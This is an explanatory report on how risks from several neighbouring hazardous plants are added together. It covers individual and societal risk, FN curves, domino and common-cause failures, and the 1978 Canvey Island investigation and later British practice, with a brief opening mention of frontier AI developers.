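# Adding up the risk from neighbouring hazardous plants: Canvey Island, Rijnmond, the Dutch external-safety rules and the comparison with frontier AI developers

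## What is added together when several hazardous plants stand near one another?

A major-hazard plant is a refinery, chemical works or storage depot that holds enough toxic, flammable or explosive material for an accident to kill people outside the site. Since the 1970s, engineers in Britain and the Netherlands have estimated how often each part of a plant might fail and how many neighbours each failure would kill. Regulators compare the resulting risk with a tolerability limit, a level above which they require reductions or refuse permission. They usually do this for one operator's site at a time, although people who live near several sites bear the risk from all of them. A cluster is a group of hazardous installations that have different operators but expose the same people, and adding up their risks is called cumulation. The same problem would arise for the companies that build the most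 capable AI systems if an accident at any of them could harm the same public.

The early cases came from two industrial areas, Canvey Island and Rijnmond. Canvey Island lies in the Thames estuary in Essex. Oil and gas companies clustered along the shore there and in neighbouring Thurrock because tankers could unload at the jetties. Rijnmond is the district around Rotterdam and its Europoort harbour. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* recounts that the large tanker port attracted refineries and chemical works, and that scarce land left only short distances between them and people's homes.

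The authorities at Canvey Island and Rijnmond both wanted to know the total risk. The Canvey investigators were instructed to determine the "overall risks" from operations in the area, according to a ministerial answer in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1978). *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant* (Cox and Comer, 1982) reports that the Rijnmond authority, after a detailed pilot study of six installations, still hoped to evaluate the risk from its whole industrial complex. The usual measures of risk differ in how well they can be added together.

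### The measures

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an accident kills a person at a given place. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005), the Dutch government's manual for these calculations, assumes that the person is unprotected and stays there throughout the exposure. Dutch law calls its version location-based risk, and the figure does not depend on whether anybody lives at the spot (Danish Environmental Protection Agency, *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, 2009). Analysts map it with contour lines that join places of equal risk. If a million people lived at places with a risk of one in a million a year, on average one of them would be killed by such an accident each year.

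Societal risk is the yearly chance of a single accident that kills at least a given number of people. It depends on where people live and work, and on how many are indoors. For toxic gas, Uijt de Haag and Ale assume that 93 per cent of residents are indoors by day and 99 per cent by night, and that people indoors are a tenth as likely to die as people outdoors.

An FN curve graphs societal risk, with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people up the side. It is easiest to build from the right. In an example from the Danish agency, the worst accident at a plant would kill about 400 people and has a frequency of one in a billion a year, so the curve starts there. The next worst would kill about 200 and has a frequency of three in a billion a year. The curve therefore rises to four in a billion at 200 deaths, because an accident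 that kills 400 also kills at least 200. Each further accident raises the curve by its own frequency.

Expected deaths per year, which the offshore oil industry calls potential loss of life, combine all this into a single number by multiplying the deaths in each possible accident by its frequency and adding the products. An accident that kills one person every hundred years and one that kills a thousand people every hundred thousand years both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, though most people would not regard them as the same danger.

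Regulators generally consider both individual and societal risk because the two serve different purposes. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* links individual risk with fairness, since no one should bear a disproportionate share, and societal risk with preventing large accidents. A lone farmhouse beside a tank may have a high individual risk but add almost nothing to societal risk, while the reverse may be true of a housing estate two kilometres away.

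### From a broken pipe to a yearly chance of death

A quantitative risk assessment produces these figures by multiplying along each chain of events and then adding the results. Uijt de Haag and Ale work through one chain for a carbon monoxide pipe and a spot 361 metres away.

The failure case, the particular way in which the plant loses its contents, is a complete rupture that lets out 100 kilograms of gas a second. Its frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or five times in ten million years. The gas threatens the spot only when the wind blows towards it, and at the Rotterdam weather station one common type of weather coincides with the right wind direction 3.68 per cent of the time. A dispersion model then gives the concentration on the centre line of the plume at that distance, 21.3 grams per cubic metre. Toxicity data turn this concentration, over the 30 minutes that the manual sets as the longest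 exposure, into an 83.5 per cent chance of death. The plume is narrower than the sector of the compass into which that wind may blow, so it covers the spot in only about 46 per cent of cases, and the chance of death there falls to 0.381. The chain ends with one multiplication:

5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.0368 × 0.381 = 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ a year

That is seven in a billion for one failure of one pipe in one kind of weather. The analyst repeats the calculation for every combination of weather type, wind direction and failure case on the site, then adds the results to get the individual risk at that spot. The method is the same for fires and explosions, except that it uses heat or blast pressure instead of gas concentration and adds a factor for the chance that a flammable cloud ignites.

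Societal risk uses the same frequencies. The analyst divides the surroundings into squares, multiplies the number of people in each square by the fraction the accident would kill, and adds the results to get N, the number of deaths. The analyst then enters the accident in the FN curve at that N, with the frequency of its chain.

The risk figures are less precise than they look. Cox and Comer estimated that the final figures of the Rijnmond pilot study could be off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, and possibly a factor of a hundred in some cases, but still thought them good enough to tell apart plants of different types and degrees of hazard. The Danish agency notes that it is not unusual for the results of teams using different data sources to differ by a factor of a hundred. Governments have kept using the method. For example, the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection's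 *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* set out revised leak frequencies and ignition models for it.

### Adding the plants

The individual risk from one site is the sum of the risks from its failure cases, and the risks from a second site are added in the same way. Suppose that three plants run by three operators surround a house. The chance per year that an accident would kill a person there is 4 in ten million for the first plant, 3 in ten million for the second and 5 in ten million for the third. Each is below one in a million, the limit that Dutch rules eventually set for homes near a major-hazard site, but their sum is 1.2 in a million, which is above it.

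Strictly, the chances of being killed by each plant do not simply add up, because a person can die only once. Independent chances of 40, 30 and 50 per cent sum to 120 per cent, but the chance of at least one of the three events is 79 per cent. For chances as small as those at the house, adding them overstates the total by less than one part in two million, which is negligible beside an uncertainty of a factor of ten.

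Any two of the three plants have a combined risk of 7, 8 or 9 in ten million, which is under the limit of one in a million. The total exceeds the limit only when the third plant arrives, whichever one that is. The newcomer's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, may be the smallest of the three. Adding the risks shows that the total is too high, but it doesn't determine which operator should reduce its share.

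Adding the risks amounts to laying one set of risk contours over another on a map. Cox and Comer proposed superimposing the risks of separate process units in this way. *Quantitative assessment of multi facility risks* (2018), a paper by the consultancy Risktec, recommends much the same for neighbouring facilities with separate assessments. It suggests exporting each assessment's risk values on its grid of points, shifting them to a common grid and adding them point by point. This method is quick and coarse, and requires no new risk calculation. Nuclear analysts also add risks this way. *Risk indicator*, from the university BOKU in Vienna, calculates the risk of severe contamination at a location as the sum of the contributions from all the power stations under study.

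Such a sum is consistent only if the assessments behind it use the same assumptions. If one operator's consultant assumes that pipes break ten times as often as another's does, the total reflects the consultants' assumptions as much as the plants themselves. Uijt de Haag and Ale prescribe standard failure rates largely so that differences between assessments reflect differences between sites. A plant-by-plant sum can also miss sources of risk that belong to no plant, such as road transport. The Member of Parliament for Canvey told the Commons (Hansard, 1978) that the island's roads already carried 56,000 movements of hazardous material a year.

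FN curves also add, one value of N at a time. The frequency of accidents that kill 30 or more people at two neighbouring plants is the sum of the frequencies at each. Uijt de Haag and Ale give a recommended limit for one establishment (the legal unit, normally one operator's site). From ten deaths upward, F should stay below one in a thousand divided by N squared, which at 30 deaths allows about 11 in ten million a year. Suppose three plants each have one possible accident that would kill 30 neighbours, with a frequency of 5 in ten million a year. Each plant meets the limit, but their combined frequency of 15 in ten million a year exceeds it.

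Whether neighbouring plants should meet the limit together is a separate question, because the limit was written for one establishment. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such limit lines give inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the proof with two systems. One kills 10 people once every ten years and the other kills 100 people once every hundred years. The limit on F is 1 divided by N, so each system exactly touches its line. If the systems' allowances are added together, as their risks are, the line for the pair is twice as high and the combined curve reaches only 55 per cent of it, so two systems that are each just tolerable become comfortably tolerable when counted as one. If the regulator keeps the original line for the pair,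 the combined curve exceeds it by 10 per cent.

Expected deaths do not have this defect. Each system causes one death a year on average and the pair causes two, wherever one draws the boundary. Evans and Verlander would therefore have regulators minimise expected harm and stop using the lines. A regulator who thinks one accident with a hundred deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with one death each would have to build that preference into the measure of harm, because expected deaths are the same in both cases.

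The total also depends on who is counted. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports that in Flanders, a plant's societal risk excludes its own employees but includes people at neighbouring establishments. If a cluster of plants became a single establishment, none of its workers would be counted, and the calculated societal risk would fall even if the plants themselves stayed the same.

### When accidents are not separate

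An FN curve shows deaths in a single event, and unconnected accidents at two plants are two events even in the unlikely case that they happen in the same year. Two accidents that each kill 30 people therefore don't count as one that kills 60. Adding the curves of the three plants above raises the frequency at 30 deaths but leaves the frequency at 50 deaths at zero. A larger accident would appear on the combined curve only if accidents at different plants were connected.

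In a domino effect, an accident at one plant causes an accident at another. Uijt de Haag and Ale describe one way this could happen between neighbouring plants. A fire under or near a tank of liquefied gas weakens the tank wall while the pressure inside rises, until the tank bursts and its contents burn in a fireball. Suppose that one in ten accidents at the first plant sets off the accident at the second, in addition to the second plant's own failures, and that the two accidents kill different people. The cluster then has a possible accident with 60 deaths, at a frequency of 0.5 in ten million a year.

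In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly separate plants or safeguards fail together, without one plant harming another. Flooding is the obvious example for plants beside tidal water. The storm surge of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Suppose each of the three plants still has a 5 in ten million chance of an accident, but 1 in ten million of this comes from a surge that would wreck all three. Accidents at a single plant become rarer, but there is now a 1 in ten million chance of an accident that kills 90 people.

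| Three plants, 30 deaths each | Accidents with 30 or more deaths, per ten million years | Accidents with 50 or more deaths, per ten million years | Expected deaths per ten million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents | 15 | 0 | 450 |
| With a domino effect between two plants | 15 | 0.5 | 465 |
| With a storm surge that strikes all three | 13 | 1 | 450 |

These figures are invented for illustration, but the pattern is general. The domino effect adds accidents that no plant would have had alone, so expected deaths rise, here by about 3 per cent. The surge leaves expected deaths unchanged but concentrates them in fewer, larger disasters, and the frequency at 30 deaths falls. A regulator who looked only at expected deaths, or at the individual risk of one house, would hardly notice either change.

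Separate assessments of each plant are likely to miss accidents that spread from one plant to another. The Dutch manual, for instance, leaves out the blast and flying fragments from a bursting pressure vessel, on the grounds that the blast matters little beyond the plant and a fragment is very unlikely to hit a person there. That is reasonable when estimating deaths from a single site. But a neighbour's storage tank is a much larger target than a person, and adding together two assessments that both ignore fragments still leaves out the risk of one hitting the tank. Adding can also count some accidents twice. Failure rates drawn from past accidents may already include some tanks that burst because of a fire next door, and a separate allowance for domino effects would count those again.

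Common causes can also make the figures for a single plant wrong, before they are added to those of its neighbours. Suppose two shut-off valves each fail to close one time in a hundred because of their own faults. If these faults are independent, both valves fail one time in ten thousand. If both valves also depend on the same power supply, and it is dead one time in a thousand when they have to close, both fail about eleven times in ten thousand. An assessment that ignored the shared supply would underestimate the frequency of unstopped leaks by a factor of about eleven, and the total for the whole cluster would be too low as well.

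## What did the 1978 Canvey Island investigation find, and what did it allow?

British safety officials first calculated the total risk from a group of neighbouring hazardous plants at Canvey Island. Albert Booth, the Secretary of State for Employment, announced the results in Parliament on 20 June 1978 and called the study the first of its kind in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978). The study grew out of a long dispute over planning permission for oil refineries.

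### From refinery permissions to a study of the whole area

In July 1964 United Refineries, a subsidiary of an Italian state-controlled oil group, applied to build a refinery on 262 acres of Canvey Island. Essex County Council refused, the company appealed, and the Minister of Housing and Local Government gave permission in December 1965. Estates Gazette's *United Refineries Ltd v Essex County Council* covers a later lawsuit over whether the company had begun work before its permission ran out. The company had spent about £30,000 on an access road and on stripping topsoil, and the judge accepted this as a start on a refinery that might cost £15 million.

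The company built no refinery but applied again in 1970, as did the American firm Occidental. Occidental got permission in 1971, and United Refineries got it for a different site in 1973. Sir Bernard Braine, the island's Member of Parliament, told the Commons (Hansard, 1974) that planning inspectors had recommended refusal after public inquiries in 1965 and 1971, and that ministers had overruled them.

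At first the islanders objected mainly to smells, pollution and the view. Their fear of accidents grew after 26 July 1970, when a passenger ship, the *Monte Ulia*, ran into the Mobil refinery's jetty and broke a pipeline. Hundreds of tons of crude oil poured into the river and caught fire, and two blazing barges drifted on the tide towards another company's wharf on Canvey, where a tanker was unloading fuel. Tugs and firemen stopped the fire before it could cause a second accident there.

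Braine raised the incident in a debate recorded in Hansard (1970). He recalled Aberfan, the Welsh village where a colliery tip slid onto a school in 1966, and said that "no one ever thought that it was his responsibility to calculate the risks". Richard Sharples, a Home Office minister, replied by describing the licensing system. Under an Act of 1928, local authorities licensed each petroleum store separately, with conditions on tank spacing, fire walls and firefighting equipment, and nobody was responsible for licensing the stores as a group.

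A government committee on health and safety at work, chaired by Lord Robens, had noticed the same gap. It warned of places with a "gradual accretion of potentially hazardous development by different employers", where a new plant could make an old one's technical problems worse and several authorities might be involved. Braine quoted the passage on the night of 23 July 1974, in a very long speech against a railway bill that would have given the refineries another mile of track. He said that companies stored about 100 million gallons of flammable and dangerous material on the island. Thirty-three residential caravans stood beside one of the tank farms, and the main housing began about 550 yards away. He argued that ministers had approved the hazards stage by stage and that nobody had ever measured their "totality".

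Anthony Crosland, the Environment Secretary, refused in June to halt construction of the refineries (Hansard, 1974), but after Braine's speech he agreed to an exploratory public inquiry into whether the government should revoke United Refineries' permission.

Two speakers in a parliamentary debate on 3 August 1978 disagreed about the year of that inquiry. Braine put the hearings in February and March 1975, while Guy Barnett, the junior environment minister who answered him, put them in the same months of 1974 (Hansard, 1978). Braine was right. His own speech of July 1974 came before Crosland agreed to any inquiry, and a ministerial answer of February 1976 places the inquiry "last year" (Hansard, 1976). Michael Heseltine, a later Environment Secretary, also gave 1975 (Hansard, 1981). Barnett may have confused the hearings with the decision to hold them, which was made in 1974.

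The inspector recommended revoking the permission. One of the assessors who advised him also proposed a study of all the risks in the area together, including how a fire or explosion at one installation might affect the others. The government put off its decision on the refinery and in 1976 asked the Health and Safety Commission to arrange the study. The Commission's operating arm, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), carried it out. The HSE was a national regulator that had recently brought together the inspectorates for factories, mines, explosives and nuclear sites. It began in April 1976 and expected to finish by the end of the year, but the study took two years and cost £400,000.

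### The plants and their hazards

The study covered a strip of the Thames shore nine miles long and two and a half miles across at its widest. On Canvey, British Gas ran a terminal that received liquefied natural gas by ship, and Texaco and London & Coastal Oil Wharves owned tank farms. The Mobil and Shell refineries, a Calor Gas plant and a Fisons fertiliser works were across the creek in Thurrock. Occidental and United Refineries had each proposed a plant on Canvey, and Mobil had proposed an extension.

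A ministerial answer in Hansard (1978) lists the main tanks of liquefied gas. Twelve tanks could hold a total of about 106,000 tonnes of natural gas. Other tanks could hold about 29,000 tonnes of petroleum gases, mainly propane and butane, and two more could hold about 16,000 tonnes of ammonia. About 33,000 people lived on the island. Two roads led off it, but they met at a single roundabout.

The investigators considered five kinds of release the main dangers: ammonia, hydrogen fluoride, liquefied natural gas, liquefied petroleum gas and large spills of flammable liquid. Ammonia and hydrogen fluoride, an acid that refineries use, are poisonous and can drift as a cloud. The two fuel gases can also drift towards houses before igniting. Burning liquid from a shattered tank could reach homes.

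The HSE's instructions emphasised the plants as a group. According to Hansard, the team had to assess the risks from "any possible major interactions between existing or proposed installations". It therefore left out the everyday fumes that had troubled residents for twenty years. It considered domino effects, such as an explosion in a process unit that throws a piece of metal through the wall of Fisons' ammonia sphere, and also an explosion aboard ships loading munitions at an anchorage off the island.

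### How the team estimated the risk

The Safety and Reliability Directorate, the branch of the UK Atomic Energy Authority that analysed accident risks, did most of the work, with help from HSE inspectors and specialists. The team visited each installation to find out what went on there, what could go wrong and what the effects would be. For each situation that could cause many casualties, it estimated the yearly probability and the number of casualties. It also covered dangerous cargoes moving by road, rail, pipeline and river. Because one team made all the estimates, it could add them consistently.

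*The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*, an article by Dunster, the HSE's deputy director general, explains how analysts arrive at such figures, a process that involves much judgement. They start from past accidents and judge how far industry has already learned from them. Past releases of toxic or flammable material had killed fairly few people compared with what might happen if everything went wrong together, so analysts also have to consider how minor past accidents might have turned out in worse circumstances.

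According to the HSE's report, which Braine quoted in the August debate, none of the companies had made a "systematic attempt to examine and document" the few events that might cause accidents in the surrounding community. Each operator knew its own plant, but the investigators had to work out for themselves how an accident there might affect the neighbours.

Barnett told the Commons that the HSE had asked the investigators to err on the side of pessimism. Dunster wrote instead that they had been as realistic as possible, but that some pessimism was almost certain to creep in. He thought it hard to argue that they had overstated either the probabilities or the casualties by more than a factor of ten. He discussed only the possibility that the Canvey figures were too high, whereas Cox and Comer's range for the Rijnmond study covered both overestimates and underestimates.

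### The estimates

Dunster's *Un organisme réglementaire face au concept de risque*, the French edition of the same article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin, gives two sets of figures from the 1978 report. They cover the individual risk near the complex from major accidents and a single point on the FN curve, the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 deaths. For both, the team compared the plants as it found them with the same plants after improvements it identified during the study. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

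| Chances per million per year | Existing plants | Existing and proposed plants | Added by the proposed plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, before improvements | 530 | 920 | 390 (74% more) |
| Individual risk, after improvements | 130 | 140 | 10 (8% more) |
| Accident killing over 1,500, before improvements | 1,700 | 2,910 | 1,210 (71% more) |
| Accident killing over 1,500, after improvements | 300 | 400 | 100 (33% more) |

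The HSE estimated that the existing plants gave a nearby resident about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being killed each year. It put the yearly chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at 1 in 590, or about 8 per cent over fifty years. If the individual risk applied equally to all 33,000 islanders, an average of 17 would die each year. Rare disasters could account for most of that average, so many decades might pass without a death. The HSE could therefore publish these figures and still say that, most likely, nobody outside the plants would be hurt.

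Without improvements, the proposed plants would have raised both individual risk and the risk of a very large accident by more than 70 per cent. Changes to their designs removed 97 per cent of the added individual risk and 92 per cent of the added large-accident risk. For the existing plants, improvements cut individual risk by 75 per cent and large-accident risk by 82 per cent.

After the improvements, the effect of the new plants depends on the measure. They would raise individual risk by 8 per cent, which sounds negligible, especially for an estimate that might be ten times too high. But they would raise the chance of a disaster with more than 1,500 deaths by a third, making up a quarter of the remaining total of 400. The refineries would pass easily if the decision were based on the average risk across the whole community, but would be harder to accept if the main worry was a single catastrophe.

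The two measures differ partly because the large-accident figure counts an accident with 1,600 deaths the same as one with 16,000, while individual risk gives the larger accident ten times the weight. If both figures describe the same population, either the large accidents at the new plants would be nearer the low end of that range, or more of the individual risk from the old plants came from accidents below the threshold, but Dunster's figures are not enough to tell which.

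The percentages are also rough. If the improved figures are rounded to the nearest ten and the nearest hundred, the true additions could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the amounts in the table. The team's pessimism matters less here, because overstating every plant's risk by the same factor would not change the percentages, but Dunster did not claim that the team had been equally pessimistic about every plant.

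### Permission without a limit

The HSE concluded from the initial estimates that the situation "had to be improved", in Dunster's words, but that none of the existing plants needed to close if the operators made the improvements. It also decided that, with the design changes, the three proposed plants did not pose a high enough risk for it to advise against them. The final planning decisions belonged to local authorities and the Environment Secretary.

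The HSE had not set a limit for the total risk beforehand. Dunster wrote that it had proposed no quantitative criteria for accepting risks and dealt with most situations case by case. He thought that some risks were too high in any circumstances, though modern techniques made such cases very rare. Below that level, whether a risk was acceptable depended on the benefits of the activity and on how easily the operator could reduce the danger further. He considered no easily reducible risk acceptable. There could therefore be no general acceptable level, since a risk tolerated at one plant might be intolerable at another where it could easily be reduced.

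This matched the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". That duty concerns what each employer can still do. The Act has no provision for an area where every plant has taken all the reasonable steps and the total risk is still large.

The HSE was more willing to use numbers for nuclear plants. Its nuclear inspectors had set reference levels below which they would not normally carry out detailed studies of further reductions. For accidental releases of radioactivity, these corresponded to a fatal cancer risk of between 0.5 and 5 in a million a year. The levels were not limits and concerned a different kind of harm, but Canvey's improved individual risk of 140 in a million was at least 28 times higher. Even if that estimate was ten times too high, the risk would still be well above the range.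 Dunster accepted that regulators worked to much lower levels for serious nuclear accidents than for most of conventional industry, a difference he called "expedient but not necessarily right".

The HSE had no risk budget for Canvey, meaning a fixed total for all the operators to share, so there was no figure at which it would have had to refuse a new plant. If it had set a limit of 135 in a million for the whole cluster, the improved existing plants would have met it at 130, but adding the proposed plants would have raised the total to 140, above the limit. A limit of 150 would have allowed them all. Without a limit, the HSE asked whether the new plants added enough risk to matter.

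### Whether improvements at old plants make room for new ones

Braine welcomed the safety measures but called the conclusion about the refineries "lunatic". The HSE had told his constituents that they lived with an exceptional danger, which it could cut by half or perhaps three quarters, and then that two new hazards could come to the island. On 26 June 1978 the investigators faced about a thousand people at a public meeting on Canvey, and Braine wrote to the Prime Minister the next day that they had "totally failed to convince them". In July, Castle Point District Council, the local planning authority, reaffirmed its opposition to any refinery.

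Booth gave the government's full reply in April 1979 (Hansard, 1979). He stressed that with all the recommended improvements Canvey would be safer than at the time of the report, even if all the proposed developments went ahead. The figures support this, since individual risk would fall from 530 to 140 in a million, and the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 deaths would fall from 1,700 to 400 in a million.

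Booth was comparing the future cluster with the cluster of 1978, but the government could also have the improvements without the refineries, which would bring the figures down to 130 and 300. Barnett had told the Commons that the HSE could if necessary compel the improvements under the 1974 Act, and this power did not depend on anyone building a refinery. Building the refineries would therefore raise the figures from 130 to 140 and from 300 to 400. The argument that the improvements made room for the refineries would have been stronger if the new companies had paid for safety at the old plants, or if the old plants could not have improved without them. There is no sign of either in the government's replies.

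The HSE could still have been right about the refineries. The jobs and fuel they would provide might justify an extra risk of 10 in a million. But that argument depends on the refineries' benefits, which the HSE left to the planning authorities to weigh, and not on reductions in risk at British Gas or Texaco.

The figures of 140 and 400 depended on every operator having finished its improvements. If a refinery had opened while the older plants were still making theirs, the actual risk would have been somewhere between the improved and unimproved totals. In July 1978 Braine asked the Environment Secretary to refuse all new hazardous development on the island until the improvements were in place (Hansard, 1978). The government did not promise this, but it assured Parliament that Mobil's extension, already under construction, would not start operating until the HSE was satisfied that it was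 safe.

### Average residents and worst-placed homes

Braine's other main objection was that the published risk was an average. He said the report gave people in the area three times the usual risk, but a family living next to the gas terminal must face far more risk than a family two miles away. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that the risk there was ten times greater, and asked for a new assessment of the homes closest to the plants.

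Barnett replied that the team had assessed the risk at particular places, including five on Canvey, all fairly close to the three installations there. The investigators had therefore done more than calculate one figure for nine miles of shore. But Barnett gave no risk for any of the five places, and Braine complained at the end of the debate that his point was still unanswered. Braine's point was right in principle, because individual risk generally falls with distance from a plant. If the total risk for a typical resident was 140 in a million, the risk at the nearest houses could be much higher. A limit on the average would not protect the people living there, and the HSE had not set a limit for the worst-placed homes either.

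Braine also thought the investigators had neglected how people would behave in an emergency. In most of the situations they considered, they expected residents to stay indoors and shut their windows. Braine asked who would have time to give the warning if a gas cloud was already moving towards the houses. Evacuation would take several hours, with people trying to leave through one roundabout while rescue services tried to get in. The HSE suggested that the authorities use its findings when they considered another road. By April 1979 Essex County Council was planning an all-weather emergency track and some minor road improvements.

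He also noticed that the published report had no appendix 10. A minister explained that it was a British Gas paper on the hazards of liquefied natural gas, which officials had decided to leave out after the printers had numbered the appendices (Hansard, 1978). The minister placed a copy in the Commons library. Braine read it and said that the company's experts thought an open-air explosion of natural gas was barely possible, a more relaxed view than was current in the United States. The paper shows that the operator with the largest store of gas had a say during the inquiry about how dangerous that gas was, though not that the team accepted the company's view.

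### What the operators had to do

The HSE went through the plants and listed what each could do about its own hazards, rather than dividing a tolerable total risk among the firms. A firm could carry out the suggestions or show that another method was equally safe. Answers in Hansard from July 1978 to April 1979 describe the main requests and the response.

| Organisation | What the HSE sought | Position in April 1979 |
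|---|---|---|
| British Gas | An empty petroleum gas pipeline; lower risk from storage and ship unloading | Pipeline empty; petroleum gas stock due to fall from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000; extra deck protection on one of two gas ships |
| Texaco; London and Coastal Oil Wharves | Containment walls with more capacity round the tank farms | Site surveys nearly complete, with decisions on the walls to follow |
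| Fisons | Studies of flying fragments, a railway accident near the ammonia sphere, ways to isolate leaks, and the emergency plan | Regular checks on ammonia purity, to protect the sphere |
| Shell | Studies of how its ammonia plant isolates leaks, and of its emergency plan | No separate report on Shell; some of the area's surveys complete and the rest in progress |
| Occidental | A new pipeline for petroleum gas; water sprays on the unit that would use hydrogen fluoride | Refinery deferred indefinitely |
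| Port of London Authority | Strict observance of an eight-knot speed limit | Notice to mariners in force |

Several of these requests were for further study, including the analysis of a fragment hitting the ammonia sphere. The team had identified this domino effect as the one most relevant to a crowded industrial area, but the detailed analysis had not yet been done when the HSE published its totals. The estimates may have included an allowance for it, but a later analysis could still have raised or lowered them.

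According to a passage of the report that Braine read to the Commons, the British Gas terminal, which mattered most, accounted for about a third of the total risk from the existing installations and would still do so after the improvements. If that share applies to individual risk, the terminal would contribute about 43 in a million after improvement, over four times as much as all three proposed developments together. If it applies equally to accidents with more than 1,500 deaths, the terminal would contribute 100 in a million, the same as the new plants. On these assumptions, closing the terminal could have fully offset the risk added by the refineries. The HSE had "serious doubts" about whether British Gas should go on storing such large amounts of liquefied gas there, but it asked for a significant reduction in the risk and did not recommend closure.

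In July 1978 the chairman of British Gas, Sir Denis Rooke, told a local newspaper that the company was handling no petroleum gas at Canvey, although the HSE had reported that its terminal stored it. Barnett confirmed the storage in the Commons a week later. The large cut in the petroleum gas stock by the following spring was an improvement, but the larger store of natural gas remained.

The HSE also told the local planning authority that it would be prudent to allow no new housing developments within about a kilometre of each potentially hazardous installation. This would keep the number of potential victims, and so the societal risk, from growing, but would do nothing for the many people already living within that distance. The main housing began only about 500 metres from one of the tank farms. The HSE did not propose moving these residents, and it raised no objection to Castle Point council's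 plan to go on allowing individual houses in gaps and on redeveloped plots within the kilometre.

Of the three proposals the HSE had cleared, only the Mobil extension was under construction by April 1979. Occidental had postponed its refinery for commercial reasons, when British refineries were using only 67 per cent of their capacity. The Environment Secretary intended to reopen the inquiry into United Refineries' permission, but Booth said the government saw no need to investigate the area as a whole any further. After a change of government in May, ministers were still reconsidering the report in June, according to Hansard (1979). Critics had meanwhile focused on the method and the size of the estimates, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The HSE commissioned a reassessment and published it in 1981, with rather lower figures.

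## What happened to the Canvey figures after 1978, and how did they shape British limits?

In 1980 the consulting engineers Cremer and Warner published a critical analysis of the 1978 estimates for Canvey Island, and in 1981 the HSE replaced the estimates with lower figures in *Canvey: a second report*. Over the next twenty years the HSE used Canvey as a benchmark for hazardous industry across Britain, and a level of risk that had applied to a whole industrial area became a limit for a single company's site.

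### Why the estimates fell

Critics disputed how often tanks and pipes fail and how clouds of heavy gas spread. Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood wrote in *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT* (1992) that an error in a failure rate passes straight into the result, and that published rates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

How far a gas cloud drifts determines how many people an accident can reach. *An Example of HSE's Assessment of Major Hazards* (Pantony and Smith, 1982) describes HSE models in which 64 tonnes of flammable gas drifted up to 800 metres in a light wind before becoming too thin to burn. On a calmer night with little mixing in the air, the cloud could travel 1,130 metres. Area grows with the square of distance, so the longer range covers about twice as much ground. Two analysts who disagreed that much about the same cloud could predict very different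 numbers of deaths, especially at Canvey, where homes stood so close to the tank farms.

The 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) put the chance of a Canvey accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year, or 200 in a million. Dunster's comparable figures for 1978, after improvements, were 300 in a million for the existing plants and 400 in a million with the proposed ones. The risk had therefore fallen by a third or a half, depending on which plants the new figure covers. It may have fallen further, because Dunster's figures counted deaths and "casualties" may include the injured.

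The fall came partly from real reductions in risk, such as British Gas's agreement to cut its stock of petroleum gas, and partly from the revised method, which made nobody safer. A new method can also change how much of the total each operator appears to cause. If analysts decided that clouds of natural gas travel only half as far as they had thought, British Gas's share of the calculated risk would fall and everyone else's would rise, even if no plant had changed.

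### The methane terminal and the refineries

Braine, the island's MP, and local campaigners kept pressing the government. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Oil refineries in Canvey Island and Thurrock area* (2011) lists the papers in the Prime Minister's 155-page file on the subject. Thatcher wrote to the chairman of the Castle Point Refineries Resistance Group in July 1979, and five days later her office was dealing with a complaint from the local Conservative MP about the government's response.

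By May 1981 a public inquiry into the British Gas methane terminal was due. David Waddington, a junior employment minister, told Braine that the HSE would give the inquiry a detailed report on the terminal's operational safety and management (Hansard, 1981). The inquiry concerned only this site, not the whole shore that the earlier investigation had covered.

The HSE made little use of its formal powers in the area. Waddington reported in October 1981 that it had served three enforcement notices since June 1978, all on the same installation, and had begun one prosecution (Hansard does not name the company). The other operators therefore made any improvements without being served a formal notice.

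Neither of the proposed refineries opened, so the HSE's totals for "existing and proposed" plants included two refineries that never operated. Occidental started building in 1972 and stopped in 1973 to review the design, according to GlobalSpec, and its abandoned site later became a nature reserve. British Gas's terminal has also closed. Castle Point Council's *Major industrial accidents* still lists two sites on the island in the upper tier of the current regulations, which covers sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances.

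### Industrial areas without a Canvey study

The Canvey work was expensive, partly because the analysts had computerised only some of the calculation. Nussey and colleagues, who worked for the HSE, still thought it was worthwhile because probability estimates kept people from arguing endlessly about the worst imaginable accident. But the HSE declined to repeat the exercise when another industrial area needed a similar study.

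Pantony and Smith describe the case, with the place disguised as "Riverside". Five companies ran neighbouring major-hazard sites on the coast: a refinery, an associated petrochemical works, and three plants that made plastics and chemicals from the petrochemical works' products. The district council wanted to know where it could safely allow new building. It had spoken to the companies but had nobody who could judge what they said. The HSE agreed to assess all five sites, but told the council it would not carry out a "Canvey" type of assessment. It lacked the resources and data to estimate probabilities, and doubted such estimates would help much with planning advice.

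Instead, the HSE calculated how far the harm from each possible accident would reach. If a fire burst a half-full 1,000-tonne sphere of liquefied gas, for instance, the fireball would have a radius of 230 metres and could badly burn people 1,200 metres away. The assessors marked these distances on a single plan covering the whole cluster, but without accident frequencies they could not add up the risks. On such a plan, a house within reach of one tank looks much the same as a house within reach of six, and a tank that might burst once in ten thousand years is treated the same as one that might burst once in a million years.

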